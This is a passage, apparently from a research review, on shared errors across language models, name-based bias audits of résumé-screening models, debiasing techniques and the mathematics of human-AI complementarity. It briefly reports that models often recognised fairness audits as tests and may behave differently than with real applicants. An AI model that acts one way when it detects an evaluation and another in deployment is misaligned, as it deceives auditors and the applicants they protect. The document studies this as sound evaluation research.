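A model may have seen the answers to exam questions in training, but forecasting questions can in principle avoid this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcome of every question was known by the end of 2025. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74.

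Because the questions were old, the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. Excluding them changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned.

A bigger problem is the measure itself. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, their errors can correlate strongly even if their forecasts are unrelated. If two people independently picked a random probability between 0.15 and 0.85 for each event, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but he took that range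 from earlier research and did not calculate it for individual people on these questions, so the comparison is unreliable. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasts moved towards the models' after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts shifted towards the models', but they also shifted towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, so it is weak evidence that people had not absorbed the models' errors. Metaculus forecasters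 were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

### Hard cases or shared flaws

Two decision-makers can fail on the same cases simply because those cases are hard. Suppose half of the questions are hard, and two unrelated models each answer every easy question and 60 per cent of the hard ones correctly. Each model is then right 80 per cent of the time. From accuracy alone, one would expect both to be wrong on 4 per cent of the questions, but both are wrong on 8 per cent, which is an error correlation of 0.25.

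Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to the work of Kim, Goel and their colleagues, although Garg was one of Kim's co-authors and Raghavan helped to found the theory. They re-analysed the two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared and some turned slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained, and the models that behaved alike tended to come from the same contributors or model families.

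However, the method calls a question hard when many of the models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared unrelated because the method treated their shared mistakes as hard questions. The similarity became visible when the researchers added other companies' models. The HELM result could therefore mean that there is no monoculture, or that nearly all the models on HELM belong to one. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement do not indicate a monoculture.

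The remedy for the applicant whom five firms reject depends on the cause. If her résumé is ambiguous, a human recruiter may misread it too, and the firms need more information about her. If the models' training data contained nobody like her, the firms need data that includes people like her. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse the second case mathematically. Suppose that one qualified person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group. A random sample of 1,000 qualified people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from the group, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes a sample of about 4,600. Training five models on the same sample with different random seeds can help when an error came from chance in the training itself, but not when the group is missing from the sample.

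Other researchers worry that models differ too much. If many models are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, whether an applicant succeeds depends on which model a firm bought. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested whether models are too similar or too different, using 50 models with between 1 and 141 billion weights. The results fell between these extremes, as the models were similar but varying the prompt produced some diversity. In the Polish disability assessments, the models also differed from one another, at least as much as the professionals did. But Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that having many equally good models to choose from may not make outcomes more varied.

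### How similar people's errors are

People's errors are not independent either. People share schooling, culture and prejudices, and in the Polish study, physicians mostly interpreted the rules one way and psychologists another. Mullainathan and Bertrand's résumé experiment could not show whether a few firms were strongly prejudiced against black applicants or most were mildly prejudiced. Applying elsewhere could help a black applicant only in the first case.

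The most direct comparison comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had several human grades for six of their sets of material. The table shows how well the four programs (Jev and the three language models) agreed with one another, and how well each human grader agreed with the average of the others. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Material | Models | People |
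| --- | --- | --- |
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Replies in conversations between invented characters | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did on everything except the essays. The gap would probably have been wider if people had been compared directly with each other rather than with an average of several people, which is usually steadier than one person's grade. But the models' agreement doesn't show that they shared errors. People may have disagreed about the chatbots because their tastes differ, in which case there was no single right grade to measure errors against.

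Models were more uniform than people in other comparisons too. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models' choices were much more alike than people's when nobody gained from agreeing or disagreeing. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well 32 models together could reproduce the spread of human opinion on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. However, this calculation treats the spread of human answers as the truth, so it cannot detect a mistake that most people share.

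Models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up some of those shared mistakes. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points, exactly as much as the models did later. Across five subject areas, the forecasters' and models' biases had a correlation of 0.87, though five areas are too few to rule out coincidence. If models do inherit such errors, a recruiter who reviews a model's rejections may repeat some of them, and the review will catch fewer errors the more the recruiter's overlap with the model's.

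## Trials of removing bias from models and from people

When a recruiter and a model share a bias, neither will catch the other's mistakes, so somebody has to remove the bias from at least one of them. Hiring is a good field for comparing how well this works because researchers have run the same test, a counterfactual audit, on employers and on models. They send pairs of applications that differ only in the name, one common among black Americans and the other among white Americans. One pair proves little because the employer may have called the first suitable applicant and stopped, but such accidents even out over thousands of pairs, and any remaining gap between the two groups comes from the names.

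### Bias among large employers

Mullainathan and Bertrand's résumé experiment left open whether a few firms were strongly prejudiced or most were mildly so. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, answered this by testing the same companies repeatedly. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US firms, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, with every job in a different county.

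Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 per cent of the rate for black applicants. Most firms discriminated mildly, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. So a black applicant whom one of these firms ignores has better chances elsewhere, and a regulator could know which firms to investigate.

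The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An audit of the whole market would have missed both groups.

### Audits of models that screen résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of the same kind, made up of applications for real job advertisements, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the employers' gap. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable racial or gender gap.

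Gao and colleagues think that changes in fine-tuning reversed the direction. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about models of that generation in general.

The average gap also understates how often the name changed the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. About 60 per cent of those answers favoured the black applicant and 40 per cent the white one, which leaves a gap of only 3 points. If the split had been even, the gap would have been zero and the model would have passed, even though changing only the name still changed its decision in 15 per cent of pairs. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Bias in the Tails*, where four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries for someone else to judge. Changing the name hardly affected the facts in a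 summary, but it affected the praise and criticism in the most extreme cases. In a simulation where a model hired from these summaries, the outcomes became unstable in both directions, which an ordinary fairness audit might miss.

Other audits disagree about which groups models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one in which black women received the worst advice, one in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and one in which white women's names got the best hiring and salary recommendations. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested models that act on their decisions. Only four of its 34 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and white men's names scored lowest in all four. The paper describes this result as the claim a replication would be most likely to overturn. All these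 studies used different models, names, résumés and questions, so they don't show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a model's bias depends on the form of the question. An earlier study of charity applications had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate, approve and rank applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. Black and white applicants' chances of reaching a shortlist differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The effect of a candidate's place in the list was about as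 large as the largest effect of any name.

The researchers almost mistakenly reported that rewording the question biased the models against black applicants. They then noticed that the two groups in that part of the test had received different applications.

A second finding casts doubt on the standard audit, which compares applications that are identical except for one detail. The models ranked such applications equal every time, even when the detail was a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They did so only 2 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Employers don't usually know that an applicant is fictitious, but models often recognise an obvious audit, so its results may be a poor guide to how they treat real applicants.

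### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. When the models were given a bare résumé and a simple question, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

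The researchers then made the task more like real recruitment by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Although the instructions against bias stayed in the prompt, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of black over white candidates and women over men. With a description of Meta, the gap between black and white candidates was 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

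Asking for reasons before the decision removed this gap, but the demand for the top 10 per cent brought it back. Reading the reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

All the commercial models in this study are now out of date, and the newer ones that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no gap. But they used minimal prompts, and the older models had also looked fair under that condition. It is not yet known whether current models stay fair when the prompt includes a company description. In another case of an instruction failing to change how a model decides, GPT-4o did not take sympathy into account when Posner and Saran told it to.

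### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a method that works inside the model. As a model reads a résumé, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Race and sex often correspond roughly to directions in that space, so résumés with black names and résumés with white names lie toward opposite ends of the race direction.

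To find the direction for race, they ran made-up scenarios with black and with white names through the model and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, and divided each component by its usual spread so that a few large numbers did not dominate. Scaled to length 1, the result is the direction *u*. They then measured where each group's average falls along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*. While the model reads a real résumé, their program replaces each activation *v* with

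v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose white names average 5 and black names −3, so that the midpoint is 1. An activation at 5 moves down by 4, one at −3 moves up by 4, and both end at 1. Everything the model has computed at right angles to that direction stays as it was. The program does this at every layer and every token, for race and for sex.

In the four edited open models, the gaps fell to under 1 point in most tests and always below 2.5, even with the company descriptions and strict selection still in place. The edit also worked on résumés without names that indicated race. The unedited models had favoured candidates in this group who mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically black institutions. This matters because deleting names is the usual way to anonymise a résumé, and *Do Large Language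 Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which nine open models could still infer applicants' identities from the remaining text.

The method lowered Mistral Small 24B's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. A simpler version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method also requires access to the activations, so an employer that rents GPT or Claude over the internet has to rely on the developer to apply it. Someone must also know in advance which trait to neutralise, and Karvonen and Marks treated only two, each with two groups.

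### Training on matched pairs

A developer can also fine-tune a model on pairs of texts that should get the same answer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did this with dialect in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, each paired with a version in standard American English that had the same meaning. Models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness, and generally rated the standard versions more favorably. The differences grew when a model was given both versions together, by about half for DeepSeek-V3.

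The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others. The paper's lists of improved traits contradict each other. When the model compared the two versions side by side, as a recruiter with a shortlist would, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than training, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

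This result comes from one small model and one training method, so a better method may exist. It still shows that a model can learn to pass the test it was trained on without becoming fairer on a different one.

### Subtracting a known offset

An institution can sometimes correct a model's scores without changing the model. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for estimating how much this would help. Three people with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking help, scoring seven qualities from 1 to 5. Four models, all since replaced, rated the same replies and usually scored them too high, most of all on empathy.

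Badawi and colleagues propose recalibrating the scores, which means subtracting the average offset, but they did not try it. As in the insurance example, the lowest mean squared error that recalibration could achieve is the original error minus the square of the average offset. This assumes that the offset is the same on new cases.

| Model and quality rated | Average offset | Mean squared error | After subtracting the offset | Error removed |
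| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, empathy | +0.82 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, guidance | +0.77 | 1.51 | 0.92 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, relevance | +0.40 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, safety | +0.22 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, understanding | +0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 | under 1% |

Claude's average rating for understanding almost matched the human average, but its typical error on a single reply was about one point on a five-point scale. Subtracting the average bias can't remove that error. Badawi and colleagues call the remaining error random, but they did not measure how much of it would change if the model rated the same reply again. Some may be noise, some may be mistakes that the model repeats on certain kinds of reply, and some comes from the human raters, who are also inconsistent.

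The models also ranked the sources of the replies in nearly the same order as the experts for guidance, with a consistency of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1. For safety, the consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69, and an offset can't correct the order because it moves every score equally. The low safety figures may overstate the disagreement, though, because the experts rated nearly every source close to the maximum, which left little difference between them to rank.

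Subtracting a model's bias from its scores has fewer uses in hiring. If a model scores every applicant half a point too high, subtracting the half point changes who passes a fixed threshold but not how applicants rank. If it scores applicants of one race too high, the employer would have to know each applicant's race and adjust scores by it, a form of unequal treatment that American civil rights law restricts.

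### What the audits of names leave out

A model can pass a bias audit based on names and still have the prejudice that the audit was meant to find. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this for an earlier generation of models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). When a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the models described them fairly positively. When it only quoted someone writing in African American dialect, the models attributed negative traits to the writer. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which summarises the study, the contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human ratings. That training improved what the models wrote about a named group but did not remove their negative reaction to the dialect.

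In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) repeated the comparison on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model rated people as more hireable when a short biography had a black name instead of a white one, by 3 points on average. But using African American dialect instead of standard English in a self-introduction lowered the hireability rating in every model, by an average of 30.5 points. However, 18 of the 19 models also rated people with black names as less self-disciplined.

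Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, a lower score for one name than for another, and overcorrected. He did not examine the models' internals or training, so this is a guess, but it would explain why names and dialect have opposite effects. The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of introductions, which he wrote with more dialect features than real applicants usually include in a formal application. No recruiters read the texts, so it is unknown whether people would have been harsher. But models that process interview transcripts or tenants' messages will often receive text in dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a consistent bias of this kind in ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers, so switching suppliers is unlikely to help.

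Word associations give similar evidence. Psychologists measure implicit bias in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone sorts words when, for example, "career" shares a key with men's names, and again when it shares one with women's names. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the test for models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must write "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. It scores 1 if it gives every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it shows no preference. Models that showed little bias when asked directly were biased on 15 of 21 stereotypes in this test.

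In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested newer models on those 15 stereotypes with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Developer's model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
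| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in two model families and had almost no effect in the others. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so part of that drop may have another cause. Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race and guilt, and hardly at all with "dark" and "light" skin, perhaps because those words have other meanings. It also had no such effect on words that merely tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "restore" and "cause". This pattern is consistent with a model recognising familiar stereotypes and avoiding them. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when a follow-up question asked whether it could be wrong.

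None of these associations is a decision about a person, and researchers disagree about how much they matter for decisions. They disagree about the human test too, and people's scores on it correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report.

### Training people

Trials on people have also found that a change in test scores can come with little change in behaviour. In 2019 the psychologist Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled nearly 500 studies that had tried to change people's scores on implicit tests. Many of the methods changed the scores, usually by a small amount. The effects on behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them. Mullainathan wrote that this kind of training has "a modest impact at best".

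Training against errors of reasoning has done better. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias. On average, a single session with a game cut the measured biases by at least 30 per cent immediately afterwards and by at least 20 per cent two months later. But the outcome was again performance on test questions, and the biases were not about race.

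Changing a firm's hiring process may reduce discrimination more than trying to change its recruiters. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps in callbacks at companies that called from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruitment, and somewhat smaller gaps at federal contractors. They suggest that discriminating firms could copy the policies of firms that discriminate less. But these findings are correlations, and firms that centralise their hiring probably differ from the rest in other ways.

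### Mullainathan's claim on four counts

Mullainathan's claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people is strongest for detecting bias, since an auditor can test a model without sending thousands of applications to real firms. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that designers of algorithms must also specify what they want, which exposes the choices behind a decision, such as the hospital program's use of spending to measure sickness. A language model asked to decide from a résumé whether to interview someone has no such stated target to inspect. An auditor has to guess which cue, format and context will reveal a bias, and the model may recognise the test.

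Editing a model's activations removed most of a racial gap that instructions had failed to remove, but most employers can only give a model instructions. No trial on people's racial bias has produced a comparable reduction.

The difference between models and people in how long a correction lasts is smaller than Mullainathan expected. A model's weights don't drift back after a correction, whereas American judges returned to their old habits once the sentencing guidelines became advisory. Large employers didn't improve on their own either, since Kline and colleagues found that each company's racial gap persisted over time. But a correction to a model may fail when somebody adds a paragraph about company culture to the prompt, and it lasts only until the next version. In OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of black names in 2024,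 and to about zero in 2026.

The claim is weakest where corrections introduce new errors. The fault in the hospital program had a known cause. With language models, fine-tuning on dialect made some traits worse, editing lowered one model's exam score by almost 4 points, and unknown changes that developers made after 2023 seem to have turned a preference for white applicants into one for black applicants. As Gao and colleagues point out, neither preference treats applicants equally.

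## The mathematics of combining a person's judgement with a model's

An institution that cannot remove all of a model's errors can still have a person review the model's decisions, in the hope that the two together will perform better than either would alone. This is called complementarity. Augmentation is a lower standard, which requires only that the person perform better with the model than without it, even if the model alone would perform better still.

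Suppose an official and a model each decide the same 100 benefit claims, and each claim has one right answer, yes or no. The official gets 80 right, the model gets 90 right, and their errors are independent, so both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the claims.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official right | 72 | 8 |
| Official wrong | 18 | 2 |

Someone who always picked the right answer when the official and the model disagreed would get 98 claims right. The official makes the final decision, but she doesn't know which answer is right on the 26 claims where they disagree. Suppose she keeps her own answer on 6 of the 8 claims that only she got right, and wrongly overrides the model on 3 of the 18 that only it got right. Together they get 72 + 6 + 15 = 93 right, compared with 90 for the model alone. If she wrongly overrides it on 7 of the 18 instead, the total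 falls to 72 + 6 + 11 = 89, and the office would do better without her review.

The final score is the model's score plus the rescues minus the wrong overrides. Because the model is more accurate, the official has 18 chances to override it wrongly and only 8 to rescue a claim. She beats the model only if she is more than 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 times as likely to keep her answer when only she is right as when only the model is. If she makes 6 rescues, she is 4.5 times as likely with 3 wrong overrides, but only 1.9 times as likely with 7. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give an average score of 85.

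### When the errors overlap

People and models find many of the same cases hard, so their errors are seldom independent. If the official's error rate is *a*, the model's is *b*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For this pair, that is 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

| Error correlation | Only official right | Only model right | Both wrong | Best possible score | How many times likelier she must be to keep a right answer than a wrong one |
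| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 98 | more than 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 95 | more than 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 92 | more than 6 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 | impossible |

In the last row, every model error is also a human error, so choosing between the two answers cannot improve on the model's accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5 it still can, but the official who scored 93 would score only 89.5 if she rescued and wrongly overrode at the same rates as before. Complementarity therefore requires both that the two make different errors and that the official can tell which answer is right.

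Averaging two numerical estimates can give a better answer than either. If a claim is worth 100, the official says 90 and the model says 112, their average of 101 is closer than both. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the better of the two answers on each case as its benchmark, which is stricter than using the better party's overall score. In the earlier example, this benchmark is 98. Choosing between the two answers can never beat it, though averaging numerical estimates sometimes can. But an office deciding whether to keep its reviewer should compare her with the model's score of 90, because it could reach 98 only if it already knew the right answers.

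### Eight patterns and seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts decisions into eight "reliance patterns" by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The last column applies these patterns to the official who scored 93.

| Person first | AI | Final | Pattern | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
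| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 72 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
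| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 2 |

The fourth row is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong advice where one's own judgement would have been right.

If the person never abandons an answer that both gave, complementarity occurs exactly when two conditions hold. Rescues must outnumber wrong overrides (6 against 3 here) for the pair to beat the AI, and right advice that corrects the person must outnumber wrong advice that misleads her (15 against 2) for the pair to beat the person. The first condition implies the second when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the second implies the first when the person is more accurate.

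People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the model both gave. The general condition accounts for this by subtracting the number of shared wrong answers they correct from the number of shared right answers they change to wrong ones. Both margins (here 6 − 3 and 15 − 2) must exceed this difference. These conditions follow from adding up the rows, so an office can use them to decide what to count but not to predict whether a new team will succeed.

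Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven earlier studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, cover cases where either the clinician or the AI was right, but not both.

| Study | Clinicians | AI | Together | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
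| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

The last three studies found complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

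Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four failures, clinicians whose first answer was right rejected wrong advice at least 85 per cent of the time, more often than in two of the three successes. The failures came from clinicians rejecting correct advice, and a more accurate AI gives them more correct advice to reject. The remedy would then be to help clinicians recognise good advice rather than to make them more suspicious. The researchers suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but all seven studies already did that, and it may have encouraged clinicians to stick to their first answer.

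The seven studies are a weak test of either explanation, because they differed in many ways besides the AI's accuracy and five used a simulated AI. The bowel lesion study narrowly missed complementarity, with 336 rescues and 350 wrong overrides. In the colitis study, just over half of the clinicians' net improvement came from cases where they and the AI had both been right or both been wrong, so taking a second look may have helped as much as the AI's advice did.

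### Following whoever is more confident

Suppose an official and a model both give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns the two into a yes or a no. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that unless the rule practically always follows the same party, there is some set of cases on which it does worse than the *less* accurate party alone. This applies even to the simple rule of following whichever party is more confident.

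The following 100 claims, constructed using the method in their proof, show how this happens. Each party approves the claims it thinks are more likely valid than not.

| Claims | Truth | Official's probability of "valid" | Model's probability of "valid" | Official | Model | More confident party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Invalid | 78% | 33% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 35 | Valid | 78% | 100% | Right | Right | Right |
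| 5 | Valid | 100% | 33% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Invalid | 33% | 78% | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 35 | Valid | 100% | 78% | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 | Valid | 33% | 100% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Total right | | | | 85 | 85 | 80 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the official gives 45 claims a 78 per cent chance of being valid, and 35 of them are. But the model gives ten of those 45 a 33 per cent chance, and all ten are invalid, so her 78 per cent is badly wrong for them. Averaging the two probabilities also scores 80. At least one party is right on every claim, so even a pair that never errs on the same case can do worse together than separately.

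An office with records of both parties' past forecasts and the outcomes could notice that claims are invalid whenever neither party is certain, and it would get all 100 right by rejecting those claims. Peng and colleagues conclude that combining forecasts successfully requires either joint records like these or independence between the parties. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 also assumes independence. It shows that if jurors vote independently and each is more often right than wrong, the majority is more accurate than any one of them.

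The theorem leaves one safe form of collaboration, in which one party decides and the other overrides only when certain. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough. The overriding party must never be wrong when it is certain, a standard that the overconfident doctors and chatbots in earlier tests would not have met. The theorem doesn't rule out complementarity for an official who reads the file, because she has more information than the two probabilities. It also applies only to the number of right decisions. If the office instead scores probabilities by their squared error, the average of the two probabilities never scores worse than the weaker party's.

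### How much overlap is too much

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to set limits on the gain from combining a person's judgement with a model's. They relate the possible gain to error correlation and to metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which someone is more confident when right than when wrong. They argue that above some level of correlation, no rule that combines answers and confidence can beat the better party, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are guessing. Below that level, the gain grows with the difference between the two parties' sensitivity. In their image recognition tests, pairs with less correlated errors gained from combining, while the others showed no clear gain.

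The direction of Guo and colleagues' result is plausible, but their published correlation threshold is not usable. The formula holds only for parties little better than chance. For two parties who are each right 80 per cent of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Guo and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether higher accuracy makes complementarity harder. Their results don't cover discussions in which a person and a model reach an answer that neither had at first.

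An office often doesn't know how accurate a model is on the cases it handles. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be sure of doing better with the model's advice than alone. For numerical forecasts, a gain is guaranteed if the model's forecasts track the truth to at least a known degree and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, guaranteeing a gain requires a more accurate model or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation. Byun and Wilder then compared people's and language models' forecasts of real events and social science results, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

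People may also fail to notice the overlap and count the same information twice. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), someone who does this achieves complementarity only if the overlap is not too large. As the overlap grows, the AI has to be better to help at all, and a weaker AI can outperform the pair on its own.

### Who answers first

A person's judgement is no longer independent of the model's if she sees the model's advice before deciding. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimates towards an AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. If the official sees the model's answer first, we also can't fill in the table of eight patterns, because we don't know what she would have decided alone.

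A person's judgement also influences the model's. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival and then consulted an AI assistant. The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's mistakes, and these repeated mistakes lowered people's final scores. To keep the two judgements separate, an office must therefore hide the official's answer from the model as well.

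Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI decide separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. If the second official is also right 80 per cent of the time and all errors are independent, the expected score in the 100-case example is

72 + (8 × 0.8) + (18 × 0.8) = 92.8

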